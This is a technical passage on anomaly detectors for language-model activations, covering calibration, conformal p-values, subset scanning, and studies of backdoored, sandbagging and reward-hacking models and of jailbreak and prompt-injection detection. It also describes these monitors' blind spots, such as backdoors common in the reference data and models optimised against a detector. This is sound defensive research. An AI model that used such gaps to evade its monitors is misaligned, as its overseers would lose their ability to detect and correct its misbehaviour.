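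The correction doesn't help with heavy tails, where extreme values are more common than under a bell curve. Suppose two features follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has moderately heavy tails, and their covariance matrix is known exactly. The chi-squared cut-off for an FPR of 2.5% then flags 4.5% of normal cases, which may be tolerable. But the cut-off for 0.1% flags 1.3%, and the one for 0.01% flags 0.7%. The relative error is largest at the strict thresholds needed to detect rare events.

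### Thresholds from held-out cases

A designer can avoid assumptions about the distribution by using a calibration set, which is a set of normal cases held out from fitting. The designer scores these cases and chooses a threshold that few of them exceed. This works for any scoring rule, including neighbour distances and reconstruction errors.

The reference cases can't also serve as the calibration set, because they score lower than new normal cases. In the example with 50 cases and ten features, the reference cases average 9.8 and new normal cases average about 13.

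If there are too few cases to set any aside, the designer can remove one case, fit the mean and covariance matrix to the others, score the removed case, and repeat this for every case. For the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, these leave-one-out scores don't even require refitting. A case with distance D² in the full fit has the leave-one-out score

n²(n − 2)D² / ((n − 1)[(n − 1)² − nD²])

With 50 cases, a D² of 20.5 becomes 36 when the case is left out of the fit. Robust fits have no formula for this conversion, so each leave-one-out score requires a new fit. The threshold is also only approximate, because these scores come from slightly different fits and depend on one another.

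### Conformal p-values

A separate calibration set gives an exact guarantee. If a new case has score s and there are n calibration cases, its conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the new case if p is at most α, the intended FPR. If the case is normal, it comes from the same source as the n calibration cases, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1. The chance that it ranks in the top share α, and is falsely flagged, is therefore at most α. This holds for any distribution of scores and any quality of detector, although a poor detector will catch few anomalies. The guarantee requires only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. *ConfHit* (2026), which applies the method to generative design, also notes this requirement.

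With n calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 200 cases this is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so a detector with α set to 0.1% would never flag anything. A detector needs at least 999 calibration cases to operate at an FPR of 0.1%. With exactly 999, it flags only cases that score higher than all of them.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, while a designer usually has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier result to show how much the actual FPR varies between sets. If the scores have no ties, the actual FPR follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 999 calibration cases and an α of 0.1%, ℓ is 1, and the actual FPR has a 14% chance of being more than twice the intended rate. With 9,999 cases, ℓ is 10 and that chance falls to 0.5%.

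A designer who wants more certainty can choose a threshold that keeps the FPR below the limit with, say, 90% probability. If the threshold is the highest of n calibration scores, the actual FPR exceeds 0.1% with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 10% at 2,302 cases. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that, with 90% probability, they are valid at every threshold at once. The adjustment reduces sensitivity somewhat. With 1,000 calibration cases, a p-value of 0.025 rises to 0.038, and the smallest possible one rises from 0.001 to 0.0046.

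### Anomalies in the calibration set

Anomalies in the calibration set usually make the detector flag too few cases, because their high scores raise the threshold. Suppose 50 of 999 calibration cases are anomalies and all of them score above every normal case. At an α of 1%, the detector flags a new case only if it scores above the tenth-highest calibration score, which belongs to an anomaly. The detector then flags no normal cases. A new anomaly of the same kind is equally likely to take any rank among the 51 anomalies, so the detector flags it only about 20% of the time. If the share of anomalies in the calibration set is larger than α, the fraction of new anomalies the detector catches is at most about α divided by that share, even with a perfect score.

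Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version of this. With n₀ normal cases and n₁ anomalies in the calibration set, the average FPR is at most

α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − G)

where G is the expected share of the calibration anomalies that score at or below the threshold. If the detector is any good, G is well below 1 − α and the real FPR is lower than intended. If the anomalies tend to score lower than normal cases, G can exceed 1 − α and the FPR can rise. This could happen with joint-only anomalies and a score that ignores dependence. The increase is small, though. Since G can't exceed 1, the FPR is at most α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1), so even with 10% contamination an intended rate of 1% can't rise above about 1.1%.

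Deleting the highest calibration scores to remove anomalies also removes normal cases, which sets the threshold too low. Bashari and colleagues instead propose Label-Trim, in which a person checks the 50 highest-scoring calibration cases and removes only the confirmed anomalies. They compared several approaches on six image datasets with an intended FPR of 1%, putting the same share of anomalies into the training and calibration data. The last column compares the number of anomalies each approach detected with the number detected without cleaning.

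| Calibration set | FPR, 1% anomalies | FPR, 3% anomalies | FPR, 5% anomalies | Relative detections, 5% anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Highest scores deleted | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Normal cases among 50 checked at random | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Label-Trim, 50 checked | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| All anomalies removed (ideal) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.0 |

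Deleting the highest scores detects the most anomalies only because it allows far too many false alarms. Using the small random sample detects nothing, because with 50 cases the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%. A small trusted sample can therefore be large enough to fit a detector with a few features but too small to set a strict threshold.

Label-Trim relies on the reviewer recognising anomalies. This is easy when an image is of the wrong kind, but when features are unusual only in combination, the reviewer would need to see which combination produced the score.

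### Drift and refitting

Calibration cases and new cases stop being exchangeable when users, topics or the model change. Even a modest change can raise the FPR well above its target. With 100 independent features and a cut-off set for an FPR of 1%, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in every feature's mean raises the FPR to nearly 5%. Chen and colleagues' detectors had a much larger increase on harmless but unfamiliar text, which set off far more alarms than the intended 5%.

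If only the mix of requests changes, the designer can reweight the calibration cases. Suppose 5% of them are in French, and the detector flags 10% of normal French conversations and 0.53% of English ones, for an overall rate of 1%. If the French share rises to 20%, the overall rate becomes 2.4%. To correct for this, the designer gives each French calibration case a weight of 4 (20% divided by 5%) and each English one a weight of 0.84 (80% divided by 95%). The p-value is then the combined weight of the new case and the calibration cases that score at least as high, divided by the total weight of all the cases, including the new one. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method in 2019. It assumes that French conversations haven't changed in other ways and that the designer knows the new shares.

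A new version of the model can alter every activation, so the mean, covariance matrix and threshold have to be estimated again from new data. Slower drift shows up in the alarm rate. Suppose a detector with an FPR of 1% usually raises about 100 alarms per 10,000 cases and then raises 240. Either normal use has changed or there are many more anomalies, and someone has to look at a sample of the alarms to find out which.

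Automatically refitting the detector on recent data would remove the extra alarms in both situations. But if a model's behaviour gradually got worse, each refit would treat the latest deterioration as normal. If the model is the same, it seems prudent to keep an old version of the detector running alongside the new one and check what the old one still flags.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a correctly calibrated detector can produce mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose a detector flags 58% of anomalies (TPR) and 5% of normal cases (FPR), similar to the better averages in Chen and colleagues' benchmark tests. If one case in 1,000 is an anomaly, then among 100,000 cases it flags 58 of the 100 anomalies and 4,995 of the 99,900 normal cases. Only 58 of the 5,053 alarms, or 1.1%, are real.

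A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more anomalies. If normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the FPR to 0.058% reduces the TPR to about 8%. The detector then catches 8 of the 100 anomalies and raises 58 false alarms, so 12% of its alarms are real.

The alternative is to keep the first threshold and pass every alarm to a second check. There are 86 false alarms for each real one, so for half of the confirmed alarms to be real, the second check has to be 86 times as likely to confirm a real alarm as a false one. A check that confirmed 90% of the real alarms and 1.05% of the false ones would leave 52 of each. For nine in ten confirmed alarms to be real, a check that still confirmed 90% of the real ones could confirm only 0.12% of the false ones.

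A useful second check needs information that the first detector doesn't have, such as a full reading of the conversation or the result of a tool call. A second detector of the same quality isn't enough. If its errors were independent of the first one's, 34 real alarms and 250 false ones would remain, so 12% would be real. If it used similar features and repeated half of the false alarms, the share would be only slightly above 1%.

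For a batch of stored cases, a designer can also limit the share of false alarms directly with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of all m cases, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and flags those k cases. Here q is the acceptable share of false alarms. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure keeps the expected share below q with conformal p-values, even though all of them depend on the same calibration set. (Fisher's method for testing whether a batch contains any anomalies at all isn't as forgiving. With three times as many test cases as calibration cases, a test meant to have a 5% error rate has one of 20.5%.)

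The procedure needs very small p-values, which require a large calibration set. To flag 50 cases out of 100,000 with at most 10% false alarms, their p-values must be no higher than 0.00005, which takes at least 19,999 calibration cases. The procedure also can't make a weak score informative, and it flags nothing if the anomalies don't stand out enough.

### Splitting the distance between the features

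When an alarm goes off, the reviewer needs to know why. The case (1.5, −1.5) from the harmfulness and refusal example has a D² of 45, and there are several ways to divide this total.

The simplest method is to add one feature at a time, as in the original calculation, which gave 2.25 to harmfulness and 42.75 to refusal. But the result depends on the order, and starting with refusal swaps the two values. A fixed order makes sense when one feature comes before the other, as a request comes before its reply. If the request features are added first, the reply features' share measures how unusual the reply is for that request.

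When the features have no natural order, the designer can average each feature's contribution over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. In this example each feature gets (2.25 + 42.75)/2 = 22.5. With p features there are 2ᵖ subsets, so exact averaging is feasible for 20 features but not for hundreds.

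Mayrhofer and Filzmoser found a much faster version, in which the share of feature k is

φ_k = (x_k − μ_k) × Σ_j (x_j − μ_j) ω_jk

where ω_jk is an entry of the inverse covariance matrix. The shares always add up to D², and computing D² already produces all the numbers needed. For (1.5, −1.5) the formula also gives 22.5 each. *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) builds on the same split.

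The fast formula sets absent features to their means instead of leaving them out. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser treat these as equivalent, but they aren't when the features are correlated. With refusal set to 0, harmfulness has a D² of 11.8, but measured alone it has a D² of 2.25. Both methods split D² equally in the example because it is symmetric, but they differ when harmfulness is 2.5 and refusal is 0, where D² is 32.9. The fast formula assigns all of it to harmfulness, because refusal is exactly at its mean. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added assigns 19.6 to harmfulness and 13.3 to refusal. That seems more informative, since an average tendency to refuse is suspicious when the content looks this harmful.

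A share can also be negative. For (2.5, 1), the fast formula gives harmfulness a share of 21.1 and refusal a share of −6.6. Refusal's share is negative because its somewhat raised value makes the high harmfulness less surprising.

For joint-only anomalies, it is more useful to separate out what each pair contributes. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser define the interaction between features j and k as

Φ_jk = 2(x_j − μ_j)(x_k − μ_k)ω_jk

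The sum over all pairs counts each interaction twice, once as jk and once as kj. For (1.5, −1.5), the pair therefore contributes 42.6 of the 45, and each feature on its own contributes 1.2. For (2.5, 2.5), the pair contributes −118 and the two features contribute 125, so D² is 6.6. The interaction is positive when the two values conflict and negative when they support each other.

The distance can also be split by principal directions. If z_k is the deviation along direction k and λ_k is the variance in that direction, then

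D² = z₁²/λ₁ + … + z_p²/λ_p

In the example, the direction h + r contributes 0 and h − r contributes all 45.

| Split of D² for (1.5, −1.5) | Result | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, then refusal | 2.25 + 42.75 | refusal is far from what harmfulness predicts |
| Shapley values | 22.5 + 22.5 | both features are involved |
| Shapley values with interaction | 1.2 + 1.2 + 42.6 | the two values conflict |
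| Principal directions h + r and h − r | 0 + 45 | the usual link between them has broken |

None of these splits can show which feature is wrong. The model may have misclassified the content, or it may have correctly classified it as harmful and failed to refuse.

With raw activations, the principal directions are usually the better choice, since a list of coordinate numbers means little to a reviewer. The reviewer can compare the reference cases with the highest and lowest values along the direction that contributed most. Jenner and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods in this way to decide whether an anomaly is bad or to debug the detector. But the largest contribution isn't always meaningful. With 4,096 independent, normally distributed directions, the largest is typically about 14 even in an ordinary case, so a contribution of 15 doesn't explain an alarm. Also, when directions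 have nearly equal variances, a small change in the reference sample can replace them with different mixtures of each other.

### Subset scanning

Subset scanning combines detection and tracing by searching for the group of activation coordinates that look most unusual together. Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error*, describe how it works for a single input:

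1. Run a set of normal inputs through the network and record every coordinate.
2. Give each coordinate of the new input a p-value, computed like a conformal p-value from that coordinate's values on the normal inputs.
3. Sort the coordinates from the smallest p-value to the largest.
4. Score the group made up of the first k coordinates, for every k up to some maximum p-value, and keep the group with the highest score.

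With J coordinates, the scan has to check only J of the 2ᴶ possible groups, because the highest-scoring group always consists of the coordinates with the smallest p-values. With the Berk–Jones statistic that Cintas and colleagues used, the score of the group containing the k smallest p-values is k × ln(1/p_k), where p_k is the largest p-value in the group. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.4 and 0.7 give scores of 4.6, 7.8, 10.5, 3.7 and 1.8 for k = 1 to 5, so the scan returns the first three coordinates.

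Cintas and colleagues tested the method on images that an attacker had altered slightly to fool a classifier. In the first layer of an autoencoder trained on clothing images, the method detected one common attack with an AUROC of 0.964. The AUROC fell to 0.909 when attacked images made up 1% of the autoencoder's training data, and to 0.823 when they made up 9%. In most of the deeper layers, the method performed at or below chance.

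The scan finds coordinates that are "unusual together" only in a limited sense, because it judges each coordinate separately and then adds up the evidence, as higher criticism does. The cases (1.5, −1.5) and (1.5, 1.5) have the same two-sided p-values and therefore the same score, although only one of them breaks the correlation. Scanning the principal directions instead of the coordinates would correct this, but it requires estimating a covariance matrix.

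The method can also scan many inputs at once, which helps when a group of inputs shares a weak anomaly. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) describes a search that alternates between finding the highest-scoring inputs for a fixed set of coordinates and the highest-scoring coordinates for a fixed set of inputs. It stops when neither step improves the score. The result may be a local maximum, so the search restarts from several random points.

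In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023), Rateike, Cintas and colleagues applied this to two older language models, BERT and OPT 6.7B. They used true statements about cities as the reference sample and scanned sets of 800 statements, 10% of which were false, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya." They scanned for high and low values separately and combined the results, because false statements could push activations either up or down.

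At layer 20 of OPT, the scan found 61% of the false statements, and 45% of the statements it flagged were false. A classifier trained on 1,739 false statements about other topics found 74%, but only 33% of those it flagged were false. On BERT, neither approach did much better than guessing. The scan's results on OPT imply that it flagged about 8% of the true statements. At that rate, if only one statement in 1,000 were false, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be for false statements.

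More recently, *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) used the scan to locate information in the last layer of Llama 3 8B, using statements that express particular personalities, ethical theories or political views. The ethical theories shared the most coordinates, 17.6% of the vector, while 2.1% to 5.5% were unique to each political view. A classifier that used only the selected coordinates did as well as one that used all 4,096, which suggests that the scan had found the relevant ones. But the groups of statements were known in advance, so the result doesn't show that the scan can explain an unexpected alarm.

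### Correcting for the search

A search through so many groups always finds one that looks unusual. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent coordinates and the scan considers p-values up to 0.05. A normal input has about 205 coordinates below that limit, and this group scores 205 × ln 20 = 614. The probability that 205 coordinates chosen in advance would all fall below 0.05 is e⁻⁶¹⁴, but the scan chooses them after seeing their p-values, so a score of 614 is normal.

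The correction is to run the same search on normal data. *Gaussian Process Subset Scanning for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Non-iid Data* (2018) simulates many datasets without anomalies, scans each one, and keeps the highest score from each. The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of these maximum scores. For activations, real held-out inputs are better than simulated ones because they preserve the correlations between coordinates. These inputs should be different from the ones used to compute the p-values, and a scan over groups of inputs should be compared with scans over normal groups of the same size.

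This corrects the alarm rate, but the list of coordinates can still be misleading. Suppose an anomaly pushes 60 of the 4,096 coordinates to p-values just under 0.001. The Berk–Jones scan returns about 262 coordinates, of which about 202 are below 0.05 by chance. If the scan instead uses higher criticism as the score and allows smaller p-value limits, it returns about 64, nearly all of them affected by the anomaly. Before interpreting the list, a reviewer can scan several similar inputs and keep only the coordinates that appear repeatedly.

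## What tests on language models have found

Researchers have tested distance scores on language models whose misbehaviour they had planted or already knew about. The scores often separate misbehaviour from normal operation, sometimes almost perfectly. But the researchers rarely check whether each feature looked normal on its own, so their results give little evidence that a joint score was necessary.

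### Models trained to answer in two ways

Johnston and colleagues used "quirky" models, which had learned to answer correctly when a prompt names one kind of character, such as Alice, and to follow a rule that sometimes gives the wrong answer when it names another, such as Bob. A prompt might ask whether Alice thinks a certain city has more than a million inhabitants. The tasks ranged from addition to judging the sentiment of a text, and the models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

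The detectors learned what was normal only from prompts with Alice-type names in the easiest quarter of the questions. They then had to separate Alice-type from Bob-type prompts in the hardest quarter. Normal inputs therefore changed between fitting and testing, as they often would in practice.

The first version of this test, from 2023, used only the names Alice and Bob. EleutherAI, the research group behind both versions, reports that a detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on it. However, a detector could succeed just by detecting the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each type, and the test prompts contained only names that were new to the detector. With the same detector on Mistral, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition. On the other tasks, detection stayed the same or got worse, often much worse.

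With varied names, detectors using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations averaged 0.816 in the paper and 0.871 in an earlier EleutherAI update. The 2023 detector, which scored 0.95, used different features, so the drop is not an exact measure of the effect of varying the names.

Names may still explain some of the success. To behave as trained, the model has to distinguish the two types of name, so its activations should differ between them whatever the question. The Mahalanobis distance also worked slightly better on questions where the faulty rule gave the correct answer (0.750 on Llama) than on those where it didn't (0.712). This could mean that the detector picks up an unusual mechanism even when the answer is ordinary, as a mechanistic detector should, or that it reacts to the type of name. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

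The next table gives the AUROCs on Llama after combining the scores from several layers. The first two scores use only trusted data for fitting. The third, the quantum-entropy score from SPECTRE, also uses the unlabelled test cases.

| Task | Mahalanobis, activations | Diagonal Mahalanobis, SAE latents | Quantum entropy, activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
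| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| City population | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| City hemisphere* | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Inference between sentences* | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Science questions* | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.791 |

On the three tasks marked with an asterisk, Llama hadn't learned to behave differently for the two types of name, so there was little for a detector to find. Without these tasks, the averages rise to 0.857, 0.843 and 0.904. Another problem with the science questions was that the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even normal test cases looked unusual.

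The results on the population and sentiment tasks are more worrying, because Llama did learn the faulty rule on both, yet the Mahalanobis distance performed at about chance. EleutherAI concluded in a second update that models may develop practically important anomalous behaviour that its methods can't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

### The gain from unlabelled test data

Using the test cases with the quantum-entropy score raised the average on Mistral from 0.816 to 0.936. The score looks for directions in which the test cases vary more than the trusted cases do. Two other methods that used the test cases did less well. A likelihood ratio between two Gaussians, one fitted to the trusted cases and one to the test cases, averaged 0.828, and a mixture of two Gaussians averaged 0.778.

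The quirky test sets suit this approach because all the anomalies in a task come from a single faulty rule. The gain should also depend on how common the anomalies are. If they all shift by 5 standard deviations in the same direction and make up half of the test cases, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 7.25. With the same shift in only one case in 1,000, it rises to 1.025, which is easy to miss.

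### Did the correlations matter?

The full covariance matrix on Llama's activations scored only 0.012 higher than a diagonal one on SAE latents. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correlations, because it changes both the features and the matrix. The SAE latents might be better features, which would make up for the simpler matrix. In the local-sparsity study, similarly, a Gaussian mixture with diagonal matrices did about as well as more elaborate scores.

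A third score, which gives clearer evidence, counts the SAE latents that are active in a new case but were never active in any trusted case. This is equivalent to setting a separate threshold of zero on each of those latents and counting how many exceed it, so the score ignores all relations between latents. It averaged 0.737 on Llama and reached at least 0.986 on all five arithmetic tasks. On those tasks, the Bob-type prompts activated more of the latents that were never active in trusted cases, so they weren't joint-only anomalies with respect to the SAE latents.

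Johnston and colleagues also compared how detectors performed across tasks and layers. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated at 0.99 with those of the latent count and at 0.97 with those of LOF on activations. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions, but the correlations show only that these detectors succeed on the same tasks and layers. They could still disagree about individual cases.

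Attribution features were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. On the sentence-inference task with Mistral, LOF reached 0.957 on attributions but 0.513 on activations. Combining the two kinds of feature didn't help on average. In EleutherAI's first update, activations alone gave 0.871, compared with 0.850 for joining the two lists of features and 0.843 for averaging the two scores.

The best predictor of success was how far apart the two groups' mean activations were:

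S = (squared distance between the two means) / (total variance of all coordinates)

No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had lower S values than Mistral, which fits the weaker results on Llama.

Pooling many small shifts can reveal anomalies that look ordinary on every coordinate, even when the coordinates are uncorrelated. If 4,096 independent coordinates each shift by 0.1 standard deviations, the sum of squared z-scores has an AUROC of 0.62. If each shifts by 0.32, the AUROC is 0.999, but separate thresholds with an overall false positive rate of 1% would still catch only about 2% of the anomalies. So the quirky anomalies might look ordinary on every raw coordinate and still fit the usual relations between coordinates. This is only a possibility, because real activations are correlated, but scoring the same activations with the sum of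 squared z-scores, which ignores correlations, would have tested it.

More flexible models of normality didn't help either. EleutherAI passed Llama's activations through a normalising flow trained on the original model. The Mahalanobis distance on the transformed activations averaged 0.737, almost the same as without the flow, while the flow's own density averaged 0.581. EleutherAI suspects that the fine-tuning or the style of the prompts had shifted the activations away from those the flow was trained on. In preliminary experiments, Johnston and colleagues found that a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance did worse than the plain one.

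### One score from every layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, ignore correlations within a layer but model them between layers. Their monitor, LCF, checks a prompt before the model writes anything:

1. Run the prompt through the model and record the activation at the last token in every layer.
2. Subtract each layer's activation from the next one's, which gives the change that each layer makes.
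3. Convert every coordinate of the change to a z-score, using means and standard deviations from 200 clean prompts. The layer's score is the square root of the sum of the squared z-scores.
4. Standardise the layer scores, again using the clean prompts.
5. Compute the Mahalanobis distance D of the list of layer scores, with a covariance matrix that Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage has stabilised.
6. If D exceeds the threshold, return a fixed safe message instead of the model's answer.

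The design suits a small sample because steps 3 and 4 need only means and standard deviations, and the covariance matrix in step 5 covers only 28 to 48 layer scores, with four to seven clean prompts per score. The threshold is the 90th percentile of leave-one-out scores, for an intended false positive rate of 10%.

Min and colleagues argue that modelling the correlations lets LCF detect a deviation spread over many layers, even if no single layer stands out. Whether modelling them helps depends on the pattern of the deviation. If the layer scores usually rise and fall together, like the 100 correlated features in the earlier example, D is more sensitive than a sum of squares when some scores rise and others fall, but less sensitive when they all rise.

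#### Backdoors

Min and colleagues trained backdoors into four models. They used each of seven kinds of attack to create two backdoors, one that makes the model insult the user and one that makes it refuse harmless requests. Without a defence, most of the backdoors worked almost every time. The table shows how often they still worked with LCF and with a simpler version that monitors only the third-from-last layer, averaged over the 14 backdoors in each model.

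| Model | Attack success, all layers | Attack success, one layer | FPR, all layers | FPR, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 9.7% | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 0.1% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.8% | 8.2% | 15.6% | 10.7% |

In the main results, backdoors succeeded an average of 4.2% of the time on Llama 3 and 1.3% on the larger Qwen, but these averages exclude one backdoor in each model that still worked about 77% of the time. With those two backdoors, the models also misbehaved on clean prompts, so clean and triggered prompts produced nearly the same scores. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of hidden backdoors, but these cases confirm that a detector can't flag misbehaviour that is common in its reference sample.

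Using all the layers clearly helped on the smaller Qwen. One backdoor in that model worked 70% of the time against the single-layer monitor and never against LCF, because its signal was strongest in the middle of the network. On the other three models, the advantage was small or absent. On the larger Qwen, attack success fell by 1.4 percentage points while the false positive rate rose by 4.9, so lowering the single-layer monitor's threshold might have achieved the same result.

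Adding layers to a monitor can also hide a signal. On the larger Qwen, one backdoor still worked 10% of the time with LCF, although the best single layer separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.989. On Llama 3, two backdoors worked 12% and 30% of the time with LCF but at most 1% of the time with the single-layer monitor.

#### False alarms above the target

LCF's average FPR on clean prompts in the backdoor tests was between 12% and 16%, above the intended 10%. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation, since there were only 200 clean prompts. The calibration procedure is probably another cause. When it leaves out a prompt, it refits the covariance matrix of the layer scores, but the means and standard deviations of the individual coordinates still include that prompt. New prompts therefore get higher layer scores than the calibration prompts did. With 4,096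 independent coordinates, the difference would be about 0.9 standard deviations in each layer. Real coordinates are correlated, so the difference is smaller, but it always raises the FPR.

At a false positive rate of 15%, LCF withholds the answer to about one harmless prompt in seven. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack and LCF caught every attack, only 0.7% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

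#### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Min and colleagues applied LCF to the original models, which had no backdoors, and measured the share of prompts it flagged.

| Type of prompt | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play from a well-known template | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
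| Milder role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Request followed by optimised nonsense text | 66% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Harmful request alone | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Harmless prompt | 13% | 17% | 17% | 22% |

LCF is best at detecting prompts with unusual wording and worst at detecting harmful content in plain language. A detector trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on plain harmful requests in all four models, so the models do contain information about the harmful content. LCF's AUROC on these requests ranged from 0.65 on Llama 3 to 0.94 on the larger Qwen. However, it isn't obvious that LCF should flag them, since a model that recognises a harmful request and refuses it is working normally.

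A prompt injection places instructions for the model inside material it is supposed to process, such as an email. LCF flagged every injection of ordinary text, both in emails and in questions about code, and every injection of malicious code into emails. When the surrounding material was also code, it flagged 43% of the code injections on Llama 3, 88% on the smaller Qwen, 91% on Gemma 2 and all of them on the larger Qwen. The false positive rate was between 13% and 19%.

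The added length of the injections didn't cause the higher scores. Within matched pairs, scores tended to rise less for the prompts that grew the most. But the text injections in the published examples are openly worded as instructions to the assistant, which makes them easy to detect. The matched sets also lack a harmless control, such as an email containing an equally unexpected quotation. Calibration required clean prompts from the same kind of material as the prompts being tested, because calibrating on a general set of instructions didn't work for emails or code.

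#### Were these anomalies joint-only?

Most of the backdoors produced an unusual score on at least one layer, so they could be detected without combining layers. On Gemma 2, a threshold on one layer's score stopped 99.9% of the attacks. In one published example on Llama 3, a prompt injection had an overall score of 19, compared with 3.5 for the clean email and a threshold of 5.2.

It is less certain that unusual combinations matter within a layer. Min and colleagues report that the most useful deviations occur in coordinates that hardly vary on clean prompts. A large shift in such a coordinate is an ordinary outlier, which a threshold on that coordinate alone could catch. They don't compare LCF with separate thresholds on the coordinates. They also don't compare it with a sum of squared layer scores, so its advantage over a single layer could come entirely from monitoring more layers rather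 than from the correlations between them.

### Comparing a model with a trained imitation

The detectors described so far test whether an activation is unusual among other activations. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, test whether it is unusual for the particular prompt. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The score for a new prompt is the difference between the two models' activations at its last token, summed over the layers. A hidden behaviour should produce a large difference because the ordinary prompts never activated it, so the public model could not learn it from them.

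This extends the reasoning of the two-feature example, where the score depended mostly on how far the refusal feature was from the value expected from harmfulness. Here the imitation gives the expected value of the whole activation, so in principle the method could detect an activation that is normal on every coordinate but wrong for its prompt.

Haselhorst and colleagues used a language model to write 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. They ranked the groups by average score and evaluated the ranking with nDCG, which is 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first and falls as they move down. The table gives the results for a score based on the angle between the activations.

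| Hidden behaviour | Models | nDCG | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors trained for the study | 4 | 0.62–0.78 | 0.18–0.31 |
| Backdoors from other sources | 4 | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Deliberately poor performance on tests | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Reward hacking | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship | 2 | 0.22–0.30 | 0.16 |

Reward hacking means getting a high score from a flawed test or reward without doing the intended task. The model in this row, based on OLMo 3, had learned to cheat on automatic tests of its code. Only one of the 518 groups was relevant. It consisted of prompts that disclosed automated grading criteria, and it ranked first. If it had ranked second, the nDCG would have been 0.63, so the perfect result depends on the position of a single group.

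Haselhorst and colleagues also point out that this model's extra training was almost entirely about graded tasks. The score may reflect the subject of that training, whether or not the model had learned to cheat. Related but harmless prompts also scored high, at 8.6 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with 22.5 for the prompts that trigger the cheating. Such a score is useful to an auditor looking for an area to investigate, but it would cause many false alarms in a monitor.

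The main results compare the rankings only with a random order. They don't show whether the imitation finds more than a Mahalanobis distance on the suspect's own activations would, or whether single coordinates were already outside their normal ranges. The score adds up the differences without accounting for how they usually vary together. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a language model wrote the prompts and judged their relevance.

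Models optimised against a detector can lower their anomaly scores, so the detection rates in these studies may not hold for them.

### Scores for generated text

Most work on distance scores for outputs concerns hallucinations, which are statements that neither the supplied material nor the model's knowledge supports. Some hallucinations may be unusual only in combination with their source. For example, a fluent, confident summary of normal length can disagree with the ordinary article it summarises. A detector can't find that mismatch from features of the summary alone.

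*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores on three older models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2). The scores included Mahalanobis distances from a Gaussian fitted to the activations of up to 1,000 training examples. The four tasks covered answers based on supplied documents, short factual answers, long factual texts and questions about things that don't exist.

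The association between the scores and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. Several scores did well on some tasks, but their ranking changed considerably between tasks and models, so a designer can't assume that a score that worked on one kind of question will work on another. The study also used only a thousand examples, which is few for estimating a covariance matrix over thousands of coordinates, so it may understate how well the Mahalanobis distance can work.

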